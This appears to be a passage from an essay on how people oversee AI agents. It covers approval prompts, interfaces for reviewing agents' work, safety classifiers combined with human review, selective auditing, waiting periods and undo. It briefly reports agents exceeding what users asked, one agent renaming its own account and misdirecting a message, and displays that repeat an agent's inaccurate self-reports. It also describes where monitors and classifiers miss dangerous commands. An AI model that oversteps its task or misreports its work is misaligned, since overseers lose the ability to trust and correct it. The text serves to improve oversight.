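Seeing a coding agent fail may make reviewers more careful only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* gave 36 programmers tasks in which an agent's work was correct, failed a visible check or contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct work came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. Overall, programmers who had already seen a visible failure caught about as many hidden defects as those who had not.

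Feedback on their own work may have helped the programmers more. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could also explain some of that rise. Asking them how sure they were would have exposed few of their misses, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases they missed. Planted errors at least let an employer measure a reviewer's performance without relying on her own assessment of it.

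Reviewers may also have a reason to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told an AI reviewer that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that an undetected error meant 10 hours of lost time. Checking a whole draft was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that error rate. People may behave differently, but a person facing the same trade-off has the same incentive to stop checking.

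Planting errors has its own hazards. If a reviewer approves a planted overpayment, the system has to withdraw it automatically before it reaches the bank. Reviewers may learn to recognise the style of planted errors, or reject sound decisions more often in case they are tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that recording reviewers' behaviour amounts to workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records for performance ratings.

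### Fewer, larger approvals

Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single permission requests, which suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its survey of approval designs, plans and displays of the exact changes to a file gave users the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gave them the least.

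Reducing the number of approvals is not enough if each one still covers many separate decisions. Cigna's doctors, for example, could sign off a whole batch of denials at once, but each denial was its own decision. By contrast, a programmer who approves an agent's complete change to one feature can ask whether its parts work together, a question that doesn't arise when approving single commands. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching related actions in this way.

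*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) varied how often an agent asks for approval under an assumed model of fatigue, in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies depended on the assumptions, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. The paper also addresses wrong-object errors by tying each approval to the action's actual effect, so that approving one payment cannot authorise another. This method required an average of 0.75 prompts per task and blocked none of 97 harmless tasks. The approvers were simulated, so the results don't show whether people would read the prompts.

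The more work one approval covers, the easier it is for the user to check only part of it. An agent may carry out a good plan badly. It may also do more than the user asked while staying within its permissions, as Salerno and colleagues found. If the user reviews the work only at the end, she may not find the problem until the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

### What better interfaces have achieved

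A clearer display might let people review a whole task without missing its details. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants used the existing display, a long record of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

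The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks' difficulty. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process prominent but doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

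The third study compared the original display with a new one built around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence. With the new display, accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average time taken by participants who found an error fell from 271 to 230 seconds. Among those who wrongly accepted an answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

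The new display may have caused the false confidence because it relied on the agent's own record to mark each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, so it repeated the answer's error. A tick based on a separate check of the website would have been better evidence.

### An automated first check

A classifier doesn't tire or skip items when the queue is long, and it can block an action before anyone could read the prompt. It therefore does well against omitted checks, rubber-stamping and late responses. It is harder to tell how much people add to it.

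In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the rest. Together, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

The testers caught 5.2 per cent of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6 per cent of commands overall. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Yang and Park's formula for estimating dependence from such counts gives a weight of about 62 per cent, which is above THERP's "high" level. Because the testers caught only six, any weight from roughly 20 to 85 per cent is plausible. The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so those verdicts did not influence them. Both probably missed some of the same commands because those commands looked harmless.

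The same counts give a different result if the person checks first. The classifier missed 110 of the 910 commands that testers approved, or 12.1 per cent, barely more than its overall miss rate of 11.0 per cent. By the same formula, the weight is about 1 per cent. In this study, adding a classifier after a person's review therefore helped a great deal, while a person reviewing after the classifier contributed very little.

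This may not apply to an expert who reviews a few escalated cases, because she has advantages that the testers mostly lacked. She knows that something triggered an alert, dangerous cases are no longer rare in her queue, and she has time to investigate. She may also know what the user meant, which the classifier can get wrong.

However, the classifier escalates only the commands it blocks, so the expert never sees the ones it wrongly allows. She can release harmless commands, but she cannot catch any of the 116 misses unless somebody also sends her a sample of what the classifier allowed.

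People may miss more errors when they check work after a machine has checked it, even if they look at all of it. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had people inspect circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected and marked the boards. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, so a record of where they looked would not have revealed the difference.

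### How much output a person needs to see

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose cases for review when each AI output comes with a confidence score. An auditor checks every output below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. The threshold rises sharply when a random check finds an error, and falls slightly with each error found below it. In the long run, the share of errors that escape review settles at a level the organisation has chosen, even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean the auditor has to review more outputs.

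An auditor who selects outputs at random would have to check 90 per cent of them to catch 90 per cent of the errors. Gibbs and colleagues' methods required substantially less checking in tests on unsafe chatbot answers, interview transcripts and data labels. The reduction depends on how well the methods' scores separate good outputs from bad ones, so there is no standard share of outputs that a person needs to check.

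*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) reaches a related result for an inexpensive automated check backed by a stronger one. If the first check's scores are well calibrated, the best policy is to accept the clearly good outputs, reject the clearly bad ones and send only those in between to the stronger check.

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right, but few reviewers are. If selection misses 10 per cent of errors and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the rest, 46 per cent of all errors remain. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of the selected errors, as the testers did, 88 per cent of all errors remain.

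*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the reviewer's errors in its rule. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *r* the probability that it is wrong after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile only if:

q < 1 − r − c / L

If a review costs £2, an error costs £200 and 5 per cent of outputs are still wrong after review, people should review only outputs that are less than 94 per cent likely to be correct. If 20 per cent are still wrong after review, the limit falls to 79 per cent. Less accurate reviewers should see fewer cases, because above that limit their review costs more than it saves.

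The selected cases also have to fit into the working day, which the refund retailer's 300 drafts did not. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* here is the time one proper review takes and *C* is the reviewers' available time. At two minutes a case, three people working seven hours each can review at most 630 cases a day, or about 6 per cent of a daily flow of 10,000.

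Reviewers also need to correct the selected cases reliably. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of American food-assistance payments, with AI flags on some cases and ordinary human review of the others. In the simulation, 25 jurisdictions would still reach their target if the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors instead of 80, and 24 would if reviewers corrected 60 per cent of flagged errors instead of 80. A case the AI failed to flag could still go to ordinary review, but a flagged case was not checked again if the reviewer failed to correct it. Checking a sample of flagged cases a second time would reduce that weakness.

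### Safe defaults, waiting periods and undo

A safe default means nothing harmful happens if nobody answers, as when a coding agent waits for approval. It limits the harm from omitted checks and late answers, but doesn't help when a person answers promptly without reading.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting agents' actions into three levels of risk. Agents carry out low-risk actions without asking, and high-risk ones wait for explicit approval. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This middle level has no safe default, because the action goes ahead if the user is away. Even a user at her desk may run out of time, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the fullest prompt. A short window suits saving a draft email, the book's own example, but not sending one.

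The book also suggests that an agent could learn from users' behaviour which actions to approve automatically. This calls for caution because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. An agent that learned from such approvals could turn a few weeks of rubber-stamping into a permanent rule.

Some tasks have no harmless default, because waiting can also do harm. If a benefits office pays nothing until an official responds, the claimant may miss her rent. If Spanish police do nothing, a woman in danger gets no protection. Frequent stalls also encourage users to remove the check. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users turn off their coding agents' prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Users are more likely to keep a default of stopping if the system asks only when stopping is worth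 the delay.

A waiting period lets work continue but delays its final effect. The refund retailer could approve payments on Monday and send them on Tuesday evening, giving its reviewers a day to catch mistakes. The delay prevents harm only if something during that day prompts someone to check the payments again.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67 per cent of the run. In a three-hour task, that gap would be two hours, so a 30-second waiting period would end long before the failure appeared. Yet 72 per cent of the runs contained earlier evidence against the error, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A checker that looked for such evidence could make a waiting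 period much more useful.

Undoing an agent's work is also difficult. Restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An agent may also have changed things outside its own state. In one case, an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name. A restored agent can also repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

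A reviewer should know which actions she can undo. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing this in the permission prompt. It would help her decide where to spend her time, although a "recoverable" label may also encourage her to approve actions without reading them.

### Protecting reviewers' attention and skill

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They propose measures for both the design of agents and the organisation of work, including questions at high-stakes moments (such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"), compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The paper does not test these measures.

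Breaks seem most useful for people who watch for rare events. They would help much less for someone who approves commands, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres found fewer growths when working without AI after it was introduced, which gives some support for having reviewers practise without it. Regular practice sessions would also show how well reviewers perform unaided, which an employer needs to know to judge whether the AI's advice helps.

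Mitchell and colleagues also want an overseer who does not gain from an approval. A hospital or benefits office can arrange this, but a programmer who supervises her own agent nearly always wants the job to finish. For high-stakes changes, her employer could have a colleague approve the agent's work instead.

Some proposals involve monitoring the reviewers. If review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, the reviewer might be tired, but might also have become more skilled. *Looks Fine to Me* found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent more of their time without typing (62 per cent against 43), probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated an idle keyboard as inattention would therefore penalise careful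 reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop in agents that learn from their users' approvals. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary because it is easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training could make later summaries more confident and even easier to skim. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened. Developers could guard against it by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

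Employers also have to decide who will act on the monitoring results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review many cases together and change the AI system or the work around it. A reviewer who misses planted errors because she has 84 seconds for a check that takes two minutes can't fix that herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, which would probably help her more than extra breaks.
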